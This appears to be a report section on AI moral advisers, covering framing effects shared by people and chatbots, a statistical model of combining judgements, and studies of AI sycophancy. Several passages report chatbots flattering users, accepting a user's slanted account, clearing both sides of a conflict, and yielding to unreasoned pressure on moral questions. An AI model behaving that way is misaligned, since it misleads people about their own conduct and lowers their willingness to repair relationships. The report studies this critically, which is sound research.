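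Giubilini and Savulescu propose a procedure of this kind, an "artificial moral adviser" whose user supplies the values. She can enter them directly, choose a ready-made set such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one, or answer questions from which the software works them out. The software then gathers the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit her values. For example, someone who cares about the environment but does not know what her paper cup is made of would learn which bin to put it in.

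Giubilini and Savulescu base the adviser's design on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". Firth analysed moral statements in terms of how such an observer would react to them. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can hold all of them in mind at once, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. Giubilini and Savulescu keep the impartiality and consistency but give up the claim to absolute verdicts. The adviser's recommendations all have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

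This is the strongest case for help from AI because it assumes only that people often fall short of their own standards, and doesn't require an answer key or moral facts. We lack the time or information to apply our principles, we let bias distort our judgements (as when racist intuitions influence committed egalitarians), and we fail to do what we have decided is right. *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* adds that such biases are often unconscious, so good intentions do not protect us from them. An adviser could help the manager without being wiser than she is, by reminding her of her own commitment to openness and telling her the hospital's rules.

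The adviser would also be robust by design, since the same values and relevant facts would always produce the same advice. Current chatbots, by contrast, usually start from a user's message with no record of her values, and their verdicts can change with the wording. The arguments for the adviser therefore apply to a system that developers would still have to build. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, which treats the proposal as foundational, attempts to build an adviser out of several language models.

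#### Whose values?

An adviser that serves its user's values would serve a bad person's values as efficiently as a good one's. To prevent this, Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters", basic constraints that a panel of moral experts would choose and no user could switch off. For instance, the adviser would never recommend killing or stealing. They accept that either may be justified in rare emergencies, but think the adviser would still be useful the rest of the time. They also argue that filters can be used without settling whether moral relativism is true, because liberal societies already enforce basic rules without settling it.

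Filters can exclude extreme advice, but they would probably not exclude the manager who puts loyalty above patient safety. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, object that software that applies its users' own values works only for people who already have the right values. People tend to think their own values are better than other people's, so such software gives them little reason to reconsider.

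Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the adviser will sometimes surprise its user. It might tell a utilitarian to give half her income to charity. She could then decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and revise her principles. Landes and colleagues expect users to accept or reject such advice without understanding how it follows from their values.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests that many people at least want to be challenged. Participants read replies from three AI advisers to everyday dilemmas and chose which they would rather ask. The most popular adviser, with 40% of choices, reasoned from the values a participant had ranked higher in a questionnaire but recommended the option those values seemed to count against. For example, it told a parent devoted to family to accept a promotion because the money would support the children. But participants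 may have already preferred the recommended option, because the researchers inferred which option each participant favoured from the questionnaire. The experiment also does not show that choosing a challenging adviser led anyone to revise a value.

#### Loss of moral skill

Landes and colleagues also argue that relying on an adviser could lead to *moral deskilling*, a decline in the ability to judge moral questions for oneself, because people who follow ready-made advice get less practice at judging. Drivers who rely on navigation apps learn their way around more slowly. Similarly, if a moral adviser stopped working, a person who had relied on it might be no better at moral judgement than before, or might be worse. Landes and colleagues consider this more serious than losing the ability to read a map, since moral skill is valuable in itself and not only for its results.

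Deskilling would also weaken the pair. *Deskilling dilemma* warns that clinicians whose moral judgement has declined may not notice when an AI's suggestion conflicts with a patient's interests or values, and they cannot correct bad advice they do not recognise. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* suggests a different danger. People who rely heavily on the same software may keep their moral intuitions, but these could come to resemble the software's output. The manager would then feel confident in her own judgement even as her errors became more closely correlated with her adviser's.

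Defenders reply that people can also learn from advice. *Deskilling dilemma* itself argues that AI need not deskill clinicians and can serve as a teaching tool, and *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical* argues for using AI to improve people's ethical skills. Both outcomes are possible. The dispute rests largely on analogy, since the evidence that Landes and colleagues cite for deskilling comes from navigation, not from measurements of moral judgement over time. The effect probably depends on whether people use the advice to replace their own thinking about a case or to inform it.

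#### Taking someone's word on moral matters

Philosophers call it *moral testimony* when one person believes a moral claim because another has asserted it. Most of us happily take someone's word that it is raining, but many philosophers find it troubling to accept on someone's word that eating meat is wrong. Landes and colleagues set out three reasons:

- Alison Hills argues that testimony can pass on knowledge but not understanding. Someone who knows that an act is wrong but not why will struggle with new cases and can't justify herself to others.
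- Iskra Fileva argues that we owe it to our community to use our own moral judgement. People who simply defer are free-riding on the thinking of others, and a community in which many people defer is less likely to notice when its authorities are wrong.
- Robert Howell and Roger Crisp argue from virtue. Someone who becomes a vegan only because a friend told her to may act well, but her action does not come from her own character, and deferring gives her no practice in practical wisdom.

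Hills, Howell and Crisp are mainly concerned with the kind of person deference produces, so their arguments count less when a good decision matters more than personal growth. If a patient may need monitoring tonight, the manager should take reliable advice whether or not she fully understands it. Their arguments also allow her to rely on the chatbot for facts, such as what the hospital's rules require. Fileva's argument is harder to set aside, because it concerns how a community finds its mistakes, and millions of people may consult the same few models.

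Another reply is that people can take advice without surrendering their judgement. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) rejects blind deference and defends a "total evidence" account, in which a user weighs an AI's output together with her other evidence. This is sensible advice in expert fields such as medicine, where people can find out how often an AI is right. But on a contested ethical question, the manager has no error rate to use in deciding how much weight to give the chatbot's verdict.

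Landes and colleagues offer a way around this difficulty by distinguishing deference from *inspiration*. A friend can tell you that it is raining, or he can point to the window so that you see it for yourself. If he only points, you don't need to trust him. Even an insincere remark can help, as when a colleague's running joke about bad statistics leads a biologist to find a mistake in her paper. Landes and colleagues therefore want advisers to prompt users to think rather than give them verdicts.

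The distinction shows how a framing-sensitive judge can still be useful. The chatbot's verdict may depend on the manager's wording, but she can assess a consideration the chatbot raises without trusting its verdict. How much this helps depends on the consideration. If the chatbot suggests that two drugs have similar labels, she can check the shelf. But she can only use her own judgement to test a suggestion that loyalty to the nurse matters less than openness, and her description of the case may already have influenced that judgement.

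## Why combining judgements does not remove a shared framing effect

The ward manager cannot tell whether her wording has affected her own view, the chatbot's or both. Splitting the difference between their views may not remove the effect. Averaging several people's guesses often cancels their mistakes, but only if the mistakes are in different directions, and wording that she and the chatbot have both read may push them in the same direction.

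### A model of two judges

The following model is an illustration with invented figures. Suppose each judge places the manager's case on a scale where positive numbers favour reporting the nurse, negative numbers favour silence and 0 is a tie. A single judgement is then

*J* = *v* + *f* + *e*.

Here *v* is the judge's stable view of the facts, *f* is the shift that the frame causes, and *e* is noise, which averages 0 over many judgements and has a standard deviation of 1. If we average two judges with equal weight, the pair's *v* and *f* are the averages of the two judges' values. Independent noise partly cancels, so the noise's standard deviation falls to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

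| Situation | Person's shift | AI's shift | Pair's shift | Pair's noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A wording moves both the same way | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| (b) A wording moves them in opposite ways | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (c) One kind of wording moves only the person | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0.71 |
| (c) Another kind moves only the AI | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0.71 |
| (d) Each judges the case under two opposed wordings | +0.4 and −0.4 | +0.4 and −0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |

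In case (a), the pair is steadier than either member but no less biased. The effect of this bias depends on how close the case is. Suppose that asking about staying silent shifts every judge by +0.4 and that asking "Should I report her?" shifts every judge by −0.4. The next table gives the chance that the average favours reporting when every judge's stable view is tied (*v* = 0) and when it clearly favours reporting (*v* = 1).

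| Judges averaged | Tie, "stay silent" | Tie, "report her" | Clear case, "stay silent" | Clear case, "report her" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 34% | 92% | 73% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% | 98% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 100% | 99.9% |

Averaging makes a question's wording nearly harmless when the judges' stable view is stronger than the shift the wording causes. When that view is weaker than the shift, averaging makes the wording nearly decisive. With 25 judges, the wording hardly affects the verdict in the clear case but almost entirely determines it in the tied case.

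The shifts in case (b) cancel exactly only because they are equally large and the two judges have equal weight. If the manager gives her own view three times the weight of the chatbot's, the combined judgement still shifts by 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2. Opposite shifts also move the two judgements 0.8 apart, so the pair would look least trustworthy when averaging worked best. A shared shift does not change the gap between them, so the manager cannot detect it by comparing her answer with the chatbot's.

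Case (c) is more favourable to combining. The pair responds to each kind of wording less strongly than the affected member does, but taking advice exposes the manager to the second kind, which would not have affected her alone. If one message contains both kinds and they push the same way, the pair shifts by 0.5, which is more than the person alone (0.4) and less than the AI alone (0.6). If each kind is equally likely to push either way, the pair's typical shift (the square root of the average squared shift) is 0.36, compared with 0.4 for the person alone. So combining can weaken unshared framing effects, though in these figures the gain over the person alone is small.

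In case (d), the shifts cancel within each judge before anyone combines the judgements. This requires the two wordings to shift the judgement by equal amounts in opposite directions. If one shifts it by +0.4 and the other by −0.2, the average shift is +0.1. It is also hard to say what the judgement has shifted from, because every description of a case uses some wording. The most we can do is define a judge's stable view as the average of its judgements over a set of reasonable descriptions, and people may disagree about which descriptions belong in the set.

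### More judges or more frames

With two judgements, the manager could make one herself and get the other from a chatbot under the same wording, which leaves a shift of 0.4 and noise of 0.71. She could instead put the two opposed wordings to one judge in separate conversations, which leaves the same noise but no shift.

The difference grows with the number of judgements. Suppose that *n* judges each consider a case under *k* wordings, that the wordings come at random from a set whose shifts have standard deviation *τ*, and that every judge shares these shifts. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in a single judgement, the variance of the overall average around the judges' stable view is

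*τ*² / *k* + *σ*² / (*n* · *k*).

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, but adding wordings shrinks both. With *τ* = 0.4 and *σ* = 1, the typical distance between the average and the stable view is as follows.

| Judges | Wordings per judge | Total judgements | Typical distance from the stable view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.11 |

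Adding judges therefore reduces noise, but reducing framing effects takes more frames. Consulting several judges may still help, despite the result in the last row, because the table measures distance from a stable view that may be mistaken. Other judges might outweigh that mistake, which more frames cannot correct.

We can state the same point in terms of *error correlation*, the degree to which two judges err in the same direction on the same cases. If each judge's error has variance *s*² and every pair of judges has error correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average of *n* judges is

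*s*² · (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) / *n*).

As *n* grows, the variance of the average judgement falls towards *ρ* · *s*² but never below it. In the example, a shared shift of ±0.4 and independent noise give *s*² = 1.16 and *ρ* = 0.16 / 1.16, or about 0.14. A researcher might dismiss such a small correlation, but it corresponds to a framing effect that adding judges cannot remove.

### Choosing a judgement instead of averaging

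People seldom average moral verdicts. If the manager favours silence and the chatbot favours reporting the nurse, there is no option halfway between them, so she will usually pick one. Her decision then has the full framing shift of the judge she follows. In case (b), where averaging would remove the effect completely, picking one answer leaves a shift of either +0.4 or −0.4.

Choosing between the judges also loses the steadying effect of averaging unless the manager has a useful basis for the choice. In the tied case with the "stay silent" wording, each judge favours reporting 66% of the time. If the manager follows their shared answer when they agree and tosses a coin when they differ, she also favours reporting 66% of the time, the same as if she had consulted one judge.

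When the two judges agree in this example, their shared verdict is to report 78% of the time under the "stay silent" wording and 22% of the time under the other. Changing the wording shifts their agreed verdicts by 57 percentage points, compared with 31 for a single judge. If the manager treated their agreement as two independent confirmations, she would be making an error known as correlation neglect.

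Choosing one judge can work better than averaging when the framing effects are not shared. In case (c), following the AI on the wording that affects only people, and the person on the wording that affects only the AI, would remove both shifts. Averaging would leave shifts of 0.2 and 0.3, and choosing wrongly both times would leave 0.4 and 0.6. To choose well, the manager must know which judge the wording has affected, but under the argument's fourth premise she cannot reliably tell. The wording may also influence her choice. If "stay silent" has made her think of a cover-up, she may find the chatbot's case for reporting more convincing than she otherwise would.

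### When a gain is guaranteed

These examples assume the size of each shift is known. In practice, the person taking advice from an AI does not know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) works out when such a person can still be sure of benefiting from its advice.

They imagine someone estimating an unknown quantity *θ*, such as the result of an experiment. Her estimate is *x* and the AI's is *y*. She knows how accurate she is, and she knows how *x* and *y* vary together, since she can easily ask the AI about many cases and compare its answers with hers. She doesn't know how closely *y* follows *θ*, because the true value is hard to learn. So she considers a range of possibilities and looks for a rule that would improve her estimates under all of them.

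Byun and Wilder assume that the errors follow a bell curve and that she has already corrected her estimate for any tendency to overshoot or undershoot. They prove that adding some positive multiple of *y* to *x* is then guaranteed to reduce her average squared error if and only if

*γ* < *δ* · Var(*x* | *θ*) / Var(*x*).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *δ* is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that she considers possible. It measures how useful the AI must be at the very least.
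- *γ* is the highest covariance that she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. It is positive if they tend to err in the same direction.
- Var(*x* | *θ*) is the variance of her estimate when the truth stays fixed, and Var(*x*) is its variance over all cases. Their ratio is the share of the variation in her estimates that comes from error.

If *γ* is zero or negative, any assured usefulness (*δ* > 0) is enough for the guarantee to hold. If *γ* is positive, the AI has to be more useful or the person less accurate to make up for it. The guarantee compares the pair only with the person alone, so it concerns what this report calls augmentation and Byun and Wilder call complementarity.

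Suppose that the truth has variance 1, that her estimates have variance 0.5, and that half of this comes from error. The ratio is then 0.5. If she is sure that the AI's covariance with the truth is at least *δ* = 0.4, the condition becomes *γ* < 0.2. Byun and Wilder also give the largest reduction in squared error that any such rule can guarantee, which is

(*δ* · Var(*x* | *θ*) / Var(*x*) − *γ*)² / Var(*y*).

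Alone, she has an average squared error of 0.5. If the AI's estimates have variance 1, the guarantee changes with *γ* like this:

| Highest possible covariance of errors (*γ*) | Guaranteed reduction in squared error | As a share of her error alone |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 or more | None | None |

A shared framing effect of ±0.4 would produce the value 0.16 if the two wordings were equally common and all other errors were independent. This effect would cut the guaranteed gain to 4% of what it would be without shared errors.

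The condition is strict because she is uncertain how *y* relates to the truth. If she knew exactly, she could gain from almost any information in *y* that her own estimate lacked. A step in Byun and Wilder's proof implies a simpler form of the condition: the covariance between *x* and *y* must be less than *δ*. The AI's estimates must therefore covary more with the truth than with hers, even on the least favourable assumption, so an AI that mostly repeats her estimates fails the condition however accurate she is.

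For yes/no decisions, Byun and Wilder construct a rule that is closer to choosing between the two judgements than to averaging them. It predicts the AI's answer from the person's estimate, then measures how far the actual answer departs from that prediction. It overrules the person only if the departure is large enough to justify doing so under every possibility she considers. Under the same condition on *γ*, this rule never lowers her expected payoff. As *γ* approaches the limit, the rule overrules her less often.

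Byun and Wilder then measured how strongly human and model forecasting errors correlate. On 181 questions from ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events, the correlation between the errors of experts and OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.96. For forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation between the errors of people and the smaller GPT-5-mini was 0.22. Neither set tested moral judgement, so these figures do not measure how strongly people's and models' moral errors correlate.

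The correlation of 0.96 needs caution. Two forecasters who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will make identical errors on every toss, so part of the correlation reflects events that neither could have foreseen. The human forecasts on ForecastBench also had an average squared error of 0.51 before correction, while always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions gives 0.25. Such a large error is surprising from experts and may mean the data were coded incorrectly, which could make the two sets of errors look more alike than they are.

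Instructing the AI to think differently from people did not reliably help. Byun and Wilder report that only one of 12 combinations of prompt and data set turned a positive correlation negative. On ForecastBench, telling GPT-5 to estimate the human error and adjust in the opposite direction raised the correlation to 0.995. The one success came from telling GPT-5-mini to take a contrarian view of the experiments, which changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. Its own squared error rose by 23%, but its forecasts became more useful when combined with the human ones, reducing the corrected human error by 6%, compared with 3% under the ordinary prompt.

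The manager could compare her moral judgements with the chatbot's on many cases and learn how closely they correlate. But without known correct answers to the contested part of her question, she could only assume a value for *δ*, and the guarantee would depend on that assumption.

### Which effects people and models share

The model doesn't show which of its cases is closest to real people and real chatbots. Finding out requires testing both on the same variations of the same stories, as Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did with 22 language models and 132 people in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*. Each story sets a moral rule against a reason for breaking it. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang holding them.

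Sauter and Schirmer varied the stories in three ways. A consequentialist variation spelled out a benefit of breaking the rule, an emotional one described the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and a relational one replaced strangers with someone close to the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each variation moved people and models towards breaking the rule. The people judged 20 stories and saw only one version of each, whereas the model figures are averages over 108 stories, so small differences between the columns mean little.

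| Variation | Change to the hostage story | People | Open models | Proprietary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could prevent more deaths and crimes | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Relational | The hostages are your family | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

People responded most to relationships, and most models responded most to stated benefits. For combining judgements, the shared direction matters more than this difference, which Sauter and Schirmer emphasise. All three variations moved people towards breaking the rule, and on average they moved all 22 models the same way. If a person's judgement and a proprietary model's were combined with equal weight, the result would shift by about 9 points on each variation. This would even out the differences between the variations without reducing the overall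 shift, much as in case (a).

It is less clear whether the same stories affect people and models most. For each model and variation, Sauter and Schirmer ranked the 20 stories by how far they shifted people's judgements and by how far they shifted the model's, then correlated the two rankings. Of the 66 correlations, 48 were positive, but their average was only about 0.17, and GPT-5.1's were all close to zero. With about 33 people per version of each story, chance alone can change the measured shift in people's judgements by about 12 points, which is as large as the average effects. The correlations would therefore look weak even if the same stories affected people and models most.

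People and models did respond differently to some individual stories. When a story contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, the variations changed people's judgements a good deal and the models' hardly at all. When the question was whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, mentioning the harm this would prevent changed people's judgements moderately but completely reversed some models' answers. Similarly, if the ward manager mentions her hospital's written policy, it might influence the chatbot more than it would a colleague.

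The human sample limits what we can conclude. The 132 participants were unpaid volunteers; 86% had a European cultural background and 71% were aged 18 to 34. They were told to go with their gut feeling, which may have strengthened their response to suffering and family ties. People who have thought about a decision for days might respond differently.

A deeper limitation is that these variations are not strictly frames. Whether the hostages are strangers or your family is a fact, and many people think it matters morally. Preventing further crimes is an additional reason to act. Even the screams give the reader some information about the hostages' condition, though the reader could have guessed it. Sauter and Schirmer describe the three dimensions as morally relevant and note that they did not test irrelevant changes for comparison. Their results show that people and models often respond to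 context in the same direction, which makes shared framing effects more plausible but does not demonstrate them.

Some effects closer to pure framing do not appear to be shared by people and models. Cheung and colleagues and Huang both measured a pull towards the word "no" in models, but people did not show it in Cheung and colleagues' comparison. Another such effect involves the emotions a narrator mentions. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an unexplained emotion to each of 4,678 short accounts of contested behaviour. For example, a narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, either "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the behaviour was from 1 to 7.

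Positive emotions generally raised the acceptability ratings and negative ones lowered them. Remorse, though negative, raised them, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator has already accepted some blame. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, at +1.21 and −1.15 points, and much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. In a second test, the models rated claims about what people deserve, such as expecting a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary or because the speaker cheated on him. Adding emotions made unreasonable claims score higher than reasonable ones in up to 20% of cases.

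Human annotators showed no such systematic shifts. This is consistent with Sauter and Schirmer's finding that emotional details move people, because Sauter and Schirmer described victims' suffering, which is a reason to help, whereas Saim and Jiang described the narrator's feelings, which usually aren't a reason for anything. Saim and Jiang also contrast their result with earlier work on Reddit quarrels, in which models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. Whether people or models respond more to emotion therefore seems to depend on whose emotion it is and how the story expresses it.

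Unshared effects of this kind match case (c), where combining helps somewhat. If "I feel awful about this" lowers a weak chatbot's rating of the manager's silence by a point and doesn't change her own, averaging the two ratings leaves a shift of half a point. None of these experiments found a wording that consistently pushes people one way and models the other, as case (b) requires. Such wordings may exist, since philosophers and non-philosophers moved in opposite directions on the question of shooting a captive, but the manager has no grounds for counting on one.

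Averaging also weakens responses that are justified. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while models rated the two campaigns about equally. Changing that one word changes the facts, and people were right to respond to it. Similarly, if learning that the nurse had hidden an earlier mistake moves the manager's judgement by 2 points and the chatbot misses its significance and doesn't move, the average moves by only 1.

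## How the person's account of a case shapes the AI's advice

In the experiments on shared framing effects, people and models judged texts that someone else had written. The ward manager writes her own description, and she probably has a leaning before she starts. Suppose she is inclined to keep quiet. She types that a conscientious nurse made a small slip at the end of a long shift, that the patient is fine, and that a report could follow the nurse for years. All of this is true, but she doesn't mention that the two drugs have similar labels, because it didn't seem important to her. The chatbot replies that her wish to protect a good colleague is understandable and that a quiet word may be enough, which looks like a second opinion agreeing with her own.

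Her leaning shaped her account, the chatbot based its advice on that account, and she took the advice as independent support for her leaning. *Sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of the merits, makes this worse, but the same thing can happen without it. A candid adviser who knew only what she typed might also recommend a quiet word, because her message doesn't mention the labels and nothing in it suggests that another patient is at risk.

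The evidence that people's existing beliefs affect how they ask a question comes mainly from searches for facts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research showing that people looking up a subject such as caffeine tend to search for its risks or its benefits, depending on what they already suspect, instead of its effects in general. They don't notice that this skews the results. Someone describing a quarrel can slant her request even more, because she chooses which events to mention as well as which words to use.

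### How closely the advice follows the account

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, directly tested whether a model's verdict on a conflict depends on which side tells the story. They used 1,000 conflicts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour. In each case the forum had cleared the original writer, and a second version told the story from the other party's side. Four models had to say whether the narrator of each version was at fault, and they could not answer that nobody was. Klem and Peters counted a model as morally sycophantic on a conflict if it cleared both narrators.

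DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the API, the direct connection meant for developers, but in only 43.0% on the public chat website. ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both sides 24.2 percentage points more often on the website than through the API. Most research on sycophancy uses the API, so its figures may not describe what ordinary users see.

A model can clear both narrators without contradicting itself, though Klem and Peters treat this as a contradiction. In one of their pairs, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether it was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". A sensible judge could think the mother was entitled to her evening and the teenager's anger was understandable. The percentages therefore overstate how often the models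 contradicted themselves. But this can't explain why the same pairs produced such different rates on DeepSeek's website and through its API.

An AI can also base its advice on the assumptions in a person's account without questioning them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared replies from eight models, all now dated, with human replies to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, and people did so in 60%. One user wanted to become more fearless on a longboard after some bad falls and a near miss with a car. A model offered strategies for building confidence, while a person replied that the fear was healthy. Similarly, if the ward manager asks how to have a tactful private word with the nurse and a chatbot supplies a script, it has accepted the manager's assumption that a private word is the right response.

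Models do not simply agree with whatever the user thinks, however. Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026), in *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, had three versions of GPT-5.4 rate 25 ambiguous scenarios from −5 (not acceptable) to +5 (acceptable), first without any opinion from the user and then after the user had stated a rating. They measured movement towards the user as

*ψ* = |*B* − *T*| − |*I* − *T*|,

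where *B* is the model's original average rating, *I* its average after hearing the user's rating, and *T* the user's rating. If a model moves from +1 to −2 after the user says −5, *ψ* is 6 − 3 = 3. The models moved most consistently towards users who disapproved. When users strongly approved, the models moved towards them only weakly or moved away. The scenarios concerned third parties, such as a financial analyst who used unapproved software, so the users were not defending themselves. But self-defence can backfire too. In an example from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, three of four models turned against a narrator who replaced the question of fault with a claim to have done nothing wrong.

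The ward manager's account may win her undeserved approval, or a defensive phrase in it may count against her. So she can't correct for her influence on the chatbot by assuming it is always a little too kind.

### Flattery in personal conflicts

The main evidence on how flattering advice affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose top comment had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human rate was 0% only because the researchers chose posts with that verdict. A fresh group of readers would have sided with some of the writers, although Cheng and colleagues report that the finding holds against other human baselines.

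They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, again ones in which readers had blamed the writer, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the writer's behaviour. In the third, participants described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, by saying whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The table shows how far the ratings of participants given flattering advice differed from those of participants given critical advice.

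| Experiment | Participants | What else varied | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | Warm or machine-like style | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined conflict | 801 | Reply said to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | Nothing | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

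The style of the reply and its supposed source made no significant difference to these effects, although participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it. Cheng and colleagues also examined messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Among participants who had received critical advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering advice. One possible reason is that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

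The chatbots in the third experiment were crude. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give their instructions in a preprint with the same title, which reported two of the three experiments. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The experiment compares automatic approval with automatic disapproval, so it can't show how much of the one-point gap came from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves and how much from criticism lowering it. Cheng and colleagues had considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

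No one knows who was in the right in the real conflicts, either. Some participants had probably behaved well, and for them the flattering chatbot gave the better verdict. But Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups had probably behaved about equally well on average. The average gap between them therefore reflects which chatbot people got rather than how well they had behaved.

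#### Why people preferred the flattering version

Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people value thinking of themselves as good, and that flattery supports this self-image without requiring them to change. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test whether a wish to feel good about oneself caused the preference. Participants also did not seem to recognise the flattery, and often described the chatbot that had agreed with them as objective, fair or honest. People who saw an adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its approval.

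The preference was also for flattery over condemnation, which does not mean that people would choose flattery over tactful honesty. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated replies, ranging from critical to extremely flattering, to conflicts at home and at work. In most conditions, they found openly sycophantic replies less warm. The exception was personal relationship conflicts, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again, and Cheng and colleagues studied similar conflicts. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes that more agreement does not always increase trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the AI expresses agreement.

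#### Later studies

The closest follow-up, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested whether knowing about the flattery protects people from it. The study used the same live-chat design with 2,610 people, but every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, so it can't confirm the original effect. Some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than those who saw no banner, but they felt about as much in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The results rule out a large benefit from the banner, but not a small one.

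*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral comparison that the *Science* experiments lacked, an AI that presents several perspectives without taking sides. But the paper is about how people feel about their interactions with other people, so it doesn't show how convinced people are that they're in the right after talking to a neutral AI. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a less alarming result. Across a range of tasks, some of them moral, making a chatbot more sycophantic had no clear effect on how polarised people's decisions became.

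The *Science* experiments are strong evidence that a chatbot's stance can change how people judge their own part in a quarrel. They are weaker evidence of how much harm current chatbots do, because these chatbots rarely approve of everything or condemn everything.

### Pressure in the right and the wrong direction

A user can also influence advice by objecting to it. If the chatbot tells the manager to report the error, she may answer that no senior nurse she knows would report it. A good adviser would change its advice more often when the objection is right than when it is wrong. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested whether models do this.

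They gave nine models factual and moral questions, each with two possible answers. The factual questions came from two standard knowledge tests, and the moral ones from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions with an approved answer to each. They then asked again, adding that experts or most people favoured one answer but giving no reason. Helpful pressure pointed to the approved answer, and misleading pressure pointed away from it. The table shows how often the models changed a wrong answer under helpful pressure and a right answer under misleading pressure, when the wording was strongest.

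| Questions | Right before any pressure | Followed helpful pressure | Followed misleading pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 69.1% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 50.3% | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, the models were more likely to follow pressure towards the right answer than towards a wrong one. On moral questions, it made almost no difference which way they were pushed. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness" and regard it as a distinct failure in moral judgement. If they are right, the manager learns almost nothing about whether she is correct when a chatbot gives way to her, because it would have done so about as often if she had been mistaken.

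The first column of the table undermines that conclusion. Before anyone put pressure on them, the models scored 50.3% on the moral questions, and guessing would score 50% because there are two possible answers, each correct half of the time. If a model's answers, and how firmly it holds them, are unrelated to the approved answers, then the answers marked right and those marked wrong are both random samples of all its answers. The model will abandon the same share of each when someone opposes it, so the rates for helpful and misleading pressure will be equal. This would happen even in a model with excellent moral judgement if the approved answers were faulty.

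GPT-4o got 84.7% of the factual questions right but only 48.6% of the moral ones, fewer than the tiny Llama 3.2 1B (53.4%). This gives some reason to suspect the moral questions or their labels, because it would be strange for a much more capable model to do no better than chance at picking the answers people approve of. Errors in the labels or in converting the questions to a two-answer format could produce this pattern, as could questions that omit the context needed to answer them.

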